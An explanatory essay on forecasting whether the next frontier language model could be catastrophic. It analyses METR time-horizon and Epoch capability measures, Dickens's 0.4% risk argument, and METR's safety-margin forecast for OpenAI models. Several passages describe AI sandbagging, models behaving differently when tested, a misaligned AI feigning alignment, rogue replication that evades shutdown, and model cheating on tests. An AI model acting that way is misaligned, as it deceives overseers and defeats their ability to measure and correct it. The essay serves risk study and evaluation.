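# Could the next frontier language model be catastrophic? Near-term risk claims and the record of forecasts about them

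## What a claim about the next model says, and how it can be checked

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability any developer has reached. Today's frontier models are large language models, which learn to write, reason and program from enormous quantities of text and then from practice on problems with checkable answers. Most now also work as agents, carrying out long, multi-step tasks on a computer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the best-known frontier models. A generation is a developer's step from one flagship model to the next, such as OpenAI's from GPT-5 to GPT-6. A release is any single model a developer makes public, and one generation may contain several.

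New generations of language models tend to bring warnings that the next one could cause a catastrophe, or start one that nobody can stop, within months or a few years. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) lists and disputes several such warnings from September 2026, all from people at Anthropic. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, gave a personal estimate of more than 10% that AI will cause human extinction within a decade. Days later the chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI could take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months.

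These are different kinds of claims, though they sound like versions of one worry. Evidence that settles one may not bear on the others.

The recent argument turns on these releases:

| Date | Release | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (selected organisations only) | Anthropic |
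| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic |
| 1 September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic |
| By September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI |

The phrase "the next model" is ambiguous when releases come close together. Anthropic released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within five months. Someone who warned in August 2026 about Anthropic's next model might have meant 5.1, which was a few weeks away, or the successor to the whole Claude 5 series, and nobody could score the warning without knowing which.

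### Four claims that travel together

The most modest claim is a capability claim, that the next model will be able to do something dangerous, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems unaided or doing the work of an AI researcher. It does not depend on how anyone uses the model, and testers can often score it within weeks of getting access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, does this before some releases. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and judged the model likely unable to fully and reliably automate research and development on frontier projects lasting several weeks. But Mythos 5 did too well for the tasks to set an upper bound on its abilities. METR also judged the model to be roughly on trend, based partly on a small amount of further evidence from Anthropic. Tests are also less reliable when a model recognises that it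 is being tested, since it may then behave differently.

Amodei's claim is about what an AI could do, so it could be true without any AI taking over anything. The period it covers ends between March and September 2027. Scoring it would require an agreed demonstration, presumably on a copy of part of the internet, and an argument about how well that copy represents the real internet.

An event claim is a stronger claim, that a catastrophe will happen within the forecast window (the period the prediction covers). It is settled on the last day of the window, or earlier if the catastrophe happens. The result can depend on the exact wording. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a measured record of accuracy on short-range questions).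 One question was when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended access by foreign nationals to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count because both models had already been out for three days, although a casual reader would have counted it.

A capability claim can come true even if the matching event claim does not. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release, and some LEAP forecasters took this as evidence that the threshold of dangerous capability had been reached. Even if it had, there might be no catastrophe, for instance because the people with access use the model to repair software.

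The trajectory claim, that the next model will start a course that ends in catastrophe later, is much harder to test. The model might speed up AI research so much that its successors arrive faster than anyone can check them, or it might pass on bad goals to models it helps to train. If the forecast period passes without a catastrophe, the claim has not failed, because the point of no return may already have gone by unnoticed. And if a catastrophe does come in 2035, tracing it to a model from 2027 will require a long causal history that people will dispute.

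Observers can score the intermediate steps a claim predicts, provided that the claimant names and dates them. Faster AI progress is an obvious candidate. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that their method of combining test results can detect a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities, such as other researchers have predicted from automating AI research. Someone who expects runaway progress by 2028 should expect measured capabilities to start rising faster before then. If they kept rising at the same rate, that would be evidence against the claim but would not refute it.

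The last type is the acceptability claim, that the risk is too high. Coxon's accusation of gambling is an example. No outcome can refute it, because taking the risk was a gamble even if it turns out well. Two people can agree on the probability of catastrophe and still disagree about whether a company may impose that risk on everyone else in exchange for the benefits. The factual premises they share can be checked, but whether the risk is acceptable is a moral and political judgment.

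In practice, people mix these together. *Will AI Kill Us All?* (LaBossiere, 2026) quotes Coxon as also saying that without a slowdown there is "a strong chance that we could all die in the immediate future". The claim gives no number or date, and it can't be scored if the companies slow down at all, because its condition would no longer hold. Hubinger's estimate is much better specified. It has an event, a lower limit on the probability and a date in 2036, although nobody would be left to score it if the event happened.

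### What counts as a catastrophe

"Catastrophic" can describe events that differ in size by a factor of millions. The lower of LEAP's two thresholds is an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. A payment network failure that expensive would qualify even if nobody was hurt. For comparison, the FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2025.

LEAP's higher threshold is a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills within five years more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of that period. That is over 800 million people. By comparison, the Second World War killed around 3% of the world's population. The median expert forecast of reaching the lower threshold by 2050 is 62%, while the median for the higher one is between 1% and 5%, depending on how fast AI progresses.

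The most severe level, above both of these, is extinction or the permanent loss of human control. Extinction is a clear event, but loss of control could happen gradually, without any deaths or a specific date, and no observer could certify at any particular moment that it was permanent. People who warn of AI takeover usually mean this level, while a critic who replies that nothing terrible has happened yet may be thinking of the lowest one. Someone can believe that an AI-driven accident with 50 deaths is likely and that human extinction from AI is very unlikely, and a forecast of "catastrophe" alone doesn't distinguish between the two.

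### Two measures of progress

Claims about the next model usually rest on some idea of how fast models are improving, and two measures dominate that discussion.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a METR paper, introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR assembled 170 tasks, mostly from software work, and timed skilled professionals on most of them. A person takes 3 seconds to pick out which of four files is a shell script, 9 minutes to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, 56 minutes to write a script that converts data from one format to another, and 8 hours to speed up a trading program with custom code for graphics chips. For each task, METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Completion times are spread out logarithmically,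 as METR researcher David Rein explains to Filan in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, and the geometric mean keeps one very slow person from dominating the estimate.

METR then runs a model several times on every task and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. It can be written as

P(success) = σ(β(ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

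Here t is how long the task takes a person, β sets how steeply the success probability falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, so the curve gives a success probability of one half. The 80% time horizon is the shorter task length at which the curve gives 80%.

The 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. For GPT-5, METR put them at 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). These values give a β of about 0.8, and the curve then predicts that GPT-5 succeeds on roughly 89% of ten-minute tasks and 26% of eight-hour ones. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons are generally about five times shorter than 50% horizons. The 80% horizon is more relevant to a threat model (a described route from a capability to a large harm) in which one mistake ends the attempt.

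A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long an AI can work alone; agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and results on individual tasks vary. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks taking people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also tidier than real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the human times come from people new to the project.

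Precision has become a problem too. METR warns on its page that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. Cotra (2026) noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that correcting a single modelling mistake had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November and uses much longer tasks. It puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a human working week, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Anyone who states a forecast in time horizons therefore needs to say which version of the measure will be used to judge it. Fithian (2026) also found,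 in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, that equal multiples of the horizon are not equal gains in ability.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) takes another route. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, fits one scale to many existing benchmarks, 41 of them in the version that Epoch AI's *Overview* describes. The model behind it is

score = σ(α(C − D)).

The score is a model's expected result on a benchmark, between 0 and 1, and σ is the same S-shaped function as before. C is the model's capability, which Epoch publishes as its ECI, and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When C equals D, the model should score 50%. The slope α sets how quickly scores rise around that point.

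Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives WeirdML and ARC-AGI the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes, 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Rising from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. A rise of 40 percentage points on one benchmark can therefore reflect a large or a modest gain in capability, and readers can't tell which from a headline about a single test.

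The scale has no natural zero or maximum. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between models are meaningful. The fit uses no information about release dates or computing power, so it does not assume a steady trend. This makes the index suitable for detecting a capability jump, a gain clearly larger than expected from the earlier trend. Its weakness is the assumption that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is false but adopt for simplicity. In their data, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images.

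The two measures agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues' capability estimates account for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizons. Neither measures danger. A high ECI doesn't directly show whether a model can design a pathogen, and it is an imperfect guide even to ordinary usefulness. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual work tasks at Epoch. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard for an employee.

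### From one generation to several years

Some people state the risk per generation and others per year or per decade, which makes close agreement look like a quarrel. If each generation carries a probability p of catastrophe, and n generations arrive every year for T years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p)^(nT).

If p is 0.4% and there are two generations a year, there will be ten generations in five years. The chance of getting through all ten is 0.996^10, or about 96.1%, so the five-year risk is about 3.9%. The one-year risk is about 0.8%.

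The formula can also be used in reverse to convert Hubinger's estimate of a 10% risk over ten years into a risk per model generation, which is about 0.5% if the risk is spread evenly across twenty generations. So someone who says the next model is 99.5% likely to be safe may agree with someone who sees a one-in-ten chance of extinction within a decade.

Few people who worry about AI would accept the assumption that the risk is spread evenly across generations. Most expect it to grow with capability, which would make the next model's risk lower than an even share and later models' risk higher. The five-year figure also depends on what counts as a generation. Counting every numbered release, at four a year, while keeping the 0.4% for each would raise the figure to 7.7% even though the actual risk hadn't changed.

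### Calibration and the Brier score

One outcome can't show whether a 10% forecast was right, but the outcomes of many such forecasts can. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Ranges can be checked the same way. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of around 15 hours and an 80th of around 40. If Cotra is calibrated, about 60% of outcomes should fall between the 20th and 80th percentiles of such forecasts.

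The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives 10% to each of ten events and one of them happens, nine questions contribute 0.01 each and the other contributes 0.81, for an average of 0.09. Someone who said 30% every time scores 0.13. Someone who said 0% every time scores 0.10, barely worse than the calibrated forecaster, despite having called an event impossible that then happened.

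The leniency of Brier scores is a serious problem for forecasts of rare disasters. If one person puts the chance of catastrophe in the coming year at 0.1%, another puts it at 5%, and no catastrophe occurs, their scores are 0.000001 and 0.0025, both excellent by ordinary standards. The quiet year favours the lower forecast by odds of only about 1.05 to 1, and it would take about 14 such years in a row to reach 2 to 1. Waiting to see whether the next model causes a catastrophe is therefore a very slow way to find out who was right about the risk. Most of the usable record consists of capability forecasts, because they resolve every few months, but a person can be good at predicting benchmark results and bad at predicting what follows from them.

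## The argument that the next model is probably safe but the risk is not negligible

In the autumn of 2025 Michael Dickens, an independent researcher, wrote a short post called "The next-gen LLM might pose an existential threat". GPT-5 and the first Claude 4.5 models were new then, so the next generation meant GPT-6 and Claude 5. Dickens was "pretty sure" these models would be safe, but the post focuses on the remaining doubt, which Dickens found too large for comfort.

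The case for safety is short. Researchers have drawn curves that relate a model's capability to what goes into training it, and these put the next generation only moderately above the current one. The current one can't take over the world, so presumably the next one can't either. Dickens lists four ways in which this could be wrong:

1. The curves might fail. There could be an odd bump between GPT-5 and GPT-6 that nobody predicted.
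2. Current models might be sandbagging, which means deliberately hiding what they can do. Testers have caught models doing this on some tests, and Dickens takes that as a sign that models are still too dumb to get away with it in general.
3. The projected level might be enough for a takeover after all, since nobody knows what level that requires. Dickens thinks we can perhaps be more than 99.99% sure that the next model won't be as smart as the smartest human. But a model can work faster than a person, copy itself, and operate computers in ways people can't. It might also be able to improve itself too quickly for anyone to respond.
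4. Something missing from the list might be wrong.

Dickens doesn't think anyone can be more than 99.9% confident on any of these four points. If each has a 0.1% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.999^4, or about 0.4%. Dickens concludes that there is at least that much chance that the next model "forces us down a path that inevitably ends in everyone dying". This is a trajectory claim, since the deaths could come years after the release.

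### Why 99.9%?

The post does not derive the ceiling, and higher confidence is sometimes justified. People who run lotteries rely on probabilities far below one in a thousand because they know exactly how the draw works. Nobody understands language models that well, and the track record is too short to make up for it. Showing from experience alone that a type of judgment fails less than once in a thousand times would take about 3,000 cases without a failure, and there have been far fewer frontier models than that.

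A 99.9% chance that the safety argument is sound looks generous given error rates in other fields. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), which examines how far to trust calculations of very small risks, cites a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious error is probably higher. The paper also cites hospital data showing that about 1–2% of drug administrations involve a wrong dose, even though such mistakes can kill.

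Sceptics of language models don't usually claim 99.9% certainty either. Thane Ruthenis, commenting on Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), was "more sure of LLMs not scaling to AGI than ever" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people in every area). Ruthenis still gave about a 20% chance to a group of scenarios in which language models scale to a transformative technology or lead to human extinction. The 20% covers all future language models, so the figure for the next one alone would be much lower.

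*The Basic Argument for AI Safety* makes an argument of the same form as Dickens's post, that reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years. Some people would start from a far lower number, because superintelligence is very unlikely to arrive in any particular decade and they see little or no evidence to raise the odds for this one. But several rich companies are trying to build superintelligence this decade, so it shouldn't be treated as a decade picked at random, and the growth in time horizons is the kind of evidence they say is missing.

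Ben Garfinkel argues on the Effective Altruism Forum that people who study existential risks tend to worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse. It can be reasonable to give an alarming new idea a 10% chance of being right on first hearing it, but nine in ten such ideas should then turn out to be harmless on closer study. The risks that remain the biggest worries are partly the ones nobody has managed to study closely. Some of Dickens's 0.4% reflects this kind of ignorance, so we should expect the estimate to shrink with better evidence. Until then, 0.4% is still the right number to use if it was right to begin with.

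### From a mistake to a catastrophe

The bigger problem is that 0.4% is the chance of a mistake in the safety argument, and a mistake is not yet a catastrophe. Ord and colleagues give the general form:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A).

A safety argument estimates the risk of catastrophe on the assumption that the argument is sound. The total risk also includes the chance that the argument is wrong and a catastrophe happens. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The total risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is flawed.

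Their main example is particle colliders. One influential analysis estimated a chance below two in a billion per year that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York would destroy the Earth by creating "strange matter". The analysis needed around 30 steps, and if each had a 0.01% chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3%, over a million times the calculated risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) has a more extreme case. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^−40 that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster, but nobody can be that sure of the physics behind the number.

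Dickens's 0.4% is P(¬A). It equals the risk of catastrophe only if P(X | ¬A) is 100%, meaning that every mistake ends in disaster, which is hard to believe. Even if the curves fail and GPT-6 turns out far more capable than anyone expected, three more things must happen before a catastrophe. The jump must be big enough to reach the level a takeover needs, the model or somebody using it must attempt one, and everyone else must fail to stop it. If those steps have chances of 20%, 20% and 50%, the chance of catastrophe given that the curves fail is 2%.

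The result depends heavily on both numbers, as these illustrative values show:

| Confidence in each of the four points | Chance of at least one error | Risk if every error is catastrophic | Risk if 1 in 10 is | Risk if 1 in 100 is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.04% | 0.004% |
| 99% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 0.39% | 0.039% |
| 95% | 18.5% | 18.5% | 1.9% | 0.19% |

So the premises don't establish 0.4% as a minimum. The number could still be about right, because someone who is 99% sure of each point and thinks one error in ten would be catastrophic gets almost the same answer. Given the error rates above, 99% doesn't seem too low.

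The four errors aren't equally dangerous. A model that hides its abilities is already deceiving its developers, which makes the later steps more likely. The errors may also overlap. Researchers fit their curves to test results, so a model that successfully hid its abilities would make the curves wrong too. If the four errors always occurred together, the chance of at least one error would be 0.1% instead of 0.4%.

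Whether the smaller figures are negligible depends on the stakes. Ord and colleagues treat a probability p of killing N people as at least as bad as the certain loss of pN lives. With about 8 billion people alive, a 0.4% chance of killing everyone is then at least as bad as 32 million certain deaths, and a 0.004% chance is at least as bad as 320,000. Even a hundredth of Dickens's estimate would be a risk that no regulator would accept for a bridge or a drug.

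Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid every act that can't be proved safe. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world, but no plausible mechanism connects the two, so not dropping it is just as likely to end the world and the expected losses cancel. For a frontier model, people have proposed mechanisms, so the losses don't cancel automatically. A developer who believes that holding back would hand the lead to someone more careless can still argue that they partly cancel. A related worry is "Pascal's mugging", in which a big enough imagined disaster justifies any demand, however unlikely the disaster is. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) dismisses this worry for AI because the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are "very far from tiny". One in 250 isn't tiny, though one in 25,000 is closer to the kind of probability the worry is about.

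Ord and colleagues recommend adding independent arguments, so that a catastrophe requires all of them to fail. The 2008 safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider did this for black holes. Several physical theories imply that any black holes the collider produced would decay at once. If they didn't, they probably couldn't shed their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have revealed any danger from charged ones. Failing that, the long lives of white dwarfs and neutron stars would still show that dangerous black holes don't form. For a language model, the argument from the curves might have a 4% chance of being flawed, and so might a separate argument that the developer could detect and shut down a model that misbehaved. If the two are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 0.16%. But independence is hard to achieve, because both arguments rely on tests and a model may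 recognise when it is being tested.

### Would it have fitted earlier models?

A commenter asked Dickens whether the same post could have appeared a year earlier. Dickens said yes, with a slightly lower probability. The main change since then was that AI models had reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and made similar progress on other hard reasoning problems. Dickens also saw a reason for the probability to fall, since each new model on the curve adds a data point and makes the curve more trustworthy, but thought being closer to human-level AI mattered more.

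That answer is reasonable for one year but harder to defend further back. In 2019 nobody could have proved that the successor to GPT-2, a model that struggled to keep a story consistent for a page, was safe, and someone could have listed the same four doubts. Yet an estimate of 0.4% would have been absurdly high. The third doubt was far smaller then because models were so far from anything dangerous that only an enormous jump in capability would have mattered. General human fallibility was the same in 2019 as in 2025, so it can't be what makes the newer number plausible. That number depends on a judgment that the remaining distance has become short, and the post says little about how short.

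### The missing piece

Some readers thought continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after release, might break the curves. Once training ends, a standard language model can keep notes or use information it is given, but its weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, stay fixed. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a keynote talk, describes continual learning as what researchers often call a major missing component of modern AI.

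One commenter argued that companies can already bring a model up to the level of the best humans in almost any specialised field, with enough work adapting it by hand. The commenter cited the Olympiad results as evidence, because written proofs allow only fuzzy, informal feedback. "So plausibly all that remains is automating something that already works", the commenter wrote. An automated version could work on whatever stumped the model, including the obstacles to better automated adaptation. The commenter also expected much bigger models in 2026 because of new hardware. Most AI servers in 2025 had between 0.6 and 1.4 terabytes of fast memory, while Nvidia's newest systems had 14 to 20 and Google's next had 49.

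Another commenter agreed that continual learning "can fill arbitrary gaps" and thought it depended more on improving existing memory systems, such as Google's ReasoningBank and MIT's SEAL, than on a breakthrough. This commenter still expected the world to be "probably okay" for another generation or so of models. They thought limited versions of continual learning might cause visible scares before dangerous versions arrived, though perhaps by only a few months.

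If this is right, the curves measure the wrong thing, because they describe models on release day, and a model that had been learning on the job for three months might be quite different. The keynote makes the related point that much safety work assumes a single model that doesn't change.

Much of what people call continual learning only gives a model a longer memory, which helps it keep track of a job but doesn't teach it deep new skills. In *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, Ruthenis doubts that today's technology could kill everyone even if it improved itself as far as it could go, because it needs far more data than a person does to acquire each ability and generalises badly from what it learns. The disagreement is about whether automating adaptation would produce a generally capable agent or only many narrow skills. The Olympiad medals show how much a company can improve a model in a field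 it has chosen, which is compatible with either answer.

### What a safe generation proves

The generation of models Dickens wrote about has arrived. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out in June 2026, and by September *AI 185 Preference Cascade* was calling GPT-6 Astra "a very good model". No catastrophe has followed. METR judged Mythos 5 to be roughly on trend, so Dickens's first worry doesn't seem to have come true for that model.

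Suppose one person thought a generation of models carried a 0.4% risk of catastrophe and another thought it carried none. The first gave a safe outcome a 99.6% chance and the second gave it 100%, so a safe outcome multiplies the odds of the first view by 0.996. If the two views started out equally likely, the 0.4% view now has a probability of 49.9%. Halving its odds would take 173 safe generations, or more than 85 years at two a year.

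Even that overstates the evidence, because Dickens's claim was about being set on a fatal path and can't be scored yet. If only a quarter of such paths would have become obvious by December 2026, the multiplier is 0.999.

A longer run of safe generations helps less than one might expect. Ten safe generations rule out, at the usual 95% level, only risks above about 26% per generation, because at 26% there is still a 5% chance of getting through all ten safely. Ruling out a risk of 0.4% would take almost 750 safe generations. These figures assume that the risk is the same for every generation, but it has surely changed, so the harmlessness of GPT-2 is very weak evidence that GPT-6 will be safe.

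Humanity's survival so far also cannot by itself show that the risk of extinction is low, because anyone around to check will find that humanity has survived, whatever the true risk. Ord and colleagues take this argument from Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom. The strange-matter analysis had overlooked the problem, and the collider ran for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out. They needed evidence about when planets formed to correct the estimate, which came out even lower, at below one in a trillion per year.

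Models' behaviour might be more informative than the absence of catastrophe. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett accepts that GPT-4's apparently ethical behaviour could be fake, but finds it more plausible that good behaviour learned in training generalises well. Barnett counts this as significant evidence about later models, though not proof. Dickens has argued elsewhere that a misaligned AI too weak to be sure of seizing control would do best to pretend to be aligned, so we would see good behaviour at this stage whether or not the models are aligned. Dickens would be reassured if an AI clearly had the ability and plenty of time to kill everyone but didn't do it.

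Pretending takes skill, however, and models that are bad at it should slip up. Ord and colleagues suggest checking estimates of rare disasters against smaller, more common ones. For AI, those would be incidents in which a model did real but limited harm or temporarily escaped its limits, and they happen often enough to count. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes a change of mind after a single incident in 2026 involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its writer had read warnings about AI for years without quite believing that a serious loss of control was plausible in the next few years.

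## The argument that measured trends leave a safety margin

Dickens relied on capability curves without working out how far the next model would be from anything dangerous. In 2025, METR tried to quantify this safety margin in reports on OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A safety margin is the gap between what a model or its projected successor can do and what a given catastrophe would require. METR measured each model, projected the strongest successor the trend could plausibly produce, and compared that successor with what an AI takeover would need. The forecast period has ended, so anyone can now check the forecast against what happened.

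### From GPT-5 to a six-month forecast

METR evaluated GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. Testing a finished model covers only that model, and a developer might use a more dangerous one internally, or have it stolen, before the public hears of it. METR therefore tried to assess future models too. It found that "incremental development" of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to lead to the dangers it was looking for. It defined incremental as an improvement no greater than that from o3, an earlier OpenAI model, to GPT-5, with no risky change in the model's design or in what it could access.

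By METR's figures, that step raised the 50% time horizon from 94 to 138 minutes, a factor of about 1.5. Another step of the same size would raise it to roughly 3 hours 20 minutes. The finding covered models up to about that level, whenever they were released, so it was close to a claim that the next model would be safe unless it was much better. METR acknowledged the circularity in November and switched to a fixed period of six months.

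METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes two other kinds of evidence for the GPT-5 result. An automated review of GPT-5's written reasoning suggested that the model wasn't underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions meant to reveal reasons the measurements might be misleading. METR expected that extending the approach to much stronger models would take considerable work.

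In the November report, on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR considered two threat models:

- **AI research automation:** AI makes AI researchers more than ten times faster than they would be without it, or sets off a rapid intelligence explosion in some other way.
- **Rogue replication:** AI systems acquire the resources they need to run independently of people, hold on to them and evade shutdown.

METR treats these two capabilities as precursors to a takeover. If models have neither, it thinks the risk is probably low, though there may be other routes. It did not assess whether the model was aligned, whether people could misuse it to make weapons, or whether it might sabotage work inside OpenAI. Even a wide margin on these two capabilities is therefore no reassurance about engineered pathogens.

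### How METR arrived at 13 hours 25 minutes

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR's earlier paper had described a long-run trend in which horizons doubled every seven months and a more recent one in which they doubled every four. The new result fell between the two predictions, so METR saw no capability jump and went on to the projection:

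1. It resampled its data many times, a technique called bootstrapping. As METR explains for its confidence intervals, this means drawing at random from families of related tasks, then from the tasks within them, then from the attempts at each task. Every sample gives a slightly different estimate of the model's horizon and of how fast OpenAI's models have improved.
2. In each sample, it extended the growth rate forward from the model's estimated horizon. It dated the starting point 60 days early, since OpenAI could have had a similarly capable model in-house before the release.
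3. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of the projections, the value that only one in forty exceeded.

For April 2026 the result was 13 hours 25 minutes. A simple calculation comes close to it. With the 60-day shift, April is about seven months after the starting point. If the horizon starts at 2.7 hours and doubles every d months, it reaches

2.7 × 2^(7/d) hours.

| Doubling time | Horizon after seven months |
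|---|---|
| 7 months | 5.4 hours |
| 4 months | 9.1 hours |
| 3 months | 13.6 hours |

The time horizon would therefore reach METR's bound if it doubled about every three months, which is faster than either trend in the original paper. It would also reach the bound with a doubling time of just under six months if the November estimate was too low and the true horizon was at the top of the confidence interval.

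The one-in-forty figure accounts for uncertainty about the measurements and the growth rate but assumes that the growth continues, so it was not METR's estimate of the overall chance that the bound would be exceeded. METR said it could not rule out a break in the trend from an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power. It had also been making projections for only about eight months. To allow for other ways of doing the calculation, METR based its conclusion on a rounder ceiling of 20 hours and said that confidential information from OpenAI supported this ceiling.

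### Why 20 hours seemed too little

A model with a 20-hour horizon should still fail more than half the time on projects that take a skilled programmer longer than that. METR's examples of such projects included rebuilding a Flash video game just by playing it, and setting up a language model to keep running when hardware fails. METR expected the 80% horizon to be around four times shorter, so models would fail more than a fifth of the time on day-long tasks. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max failed all five attempts at each of two very long projects, a text adventure game and a program that recommends when and where to stargaze.

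METR's argument against a tenfold speed-up is that, in at least some areas, reviewing, correcting and understanding AI-written code takes more than 10% of the time a person would have needed to write it. If checking takes exactly 10%, a researcher can't work more than ten times faster, even if the AI writes the code instantly. At 25%, the limit is four times. Going past the limit means leaving most of the work unchecked, which makes sense only if the AI hardly ever makes mistakes.

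A model trying to survive on its own would need even more reliability, because police and fraud investigators would be working against it. If an escape took ten steps, each with an 80% chance of success, and any failure exposed the model, it would have about an 11% chance of completing all ten.

METR also treated its time horizons as a rough upper limit on what models could do in the real world, because it believed that its tests overstate their abilities. In its randomised trial, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools, although they thought the tools were speeding them up. AI agents that could solve hour-long programming problems still made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine.

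Later evidence, including Hong's tests on real work at Epoch, mostly supports that assumption. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projected time horizons with what OpenAI and Google report about their internal AI work. At 80% reliability, the projections were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Part of the gap may come from Naam's conversion of ECI scores into time horizons, but the projections would still exceed both companies' figures if the gap were a tenth as large.

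METR gave reasons for thinking that 20 hours was too little, but it didn't say how many hours would be enough. This is the weakest part of the argument, because a reader can't tell whether the margin was a factor of two or of a hundred.

The argument also depended on statements from OpenAI that METR assumed were true and did not verify. OpenAI said it hadn't suppressed the relevant abilities, hadn't trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

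### What happened by April 2026

These are the relevant results:

| Model | METR published | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2.7 hours | 1.25 to 5.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (cheating counted as failure) | June 2026 | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |

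Opus 4.6 came close to the bound two months early. METR tested Mythos Preview in March, and The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports a result above the bound. So the best models went from under three hours to around METR's worst case, or past it, within the forecast period. Anyone who read the report in November as saying that no AI would exceed 13 hours by April would have been wrong.

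But METR's forecast was about OpenAI, and both of these models are Anthropic's. Anthropic was already ahead on this measure. METR first estimated 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in the same month as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A bound for the whole industry would have had to start from that estimate.

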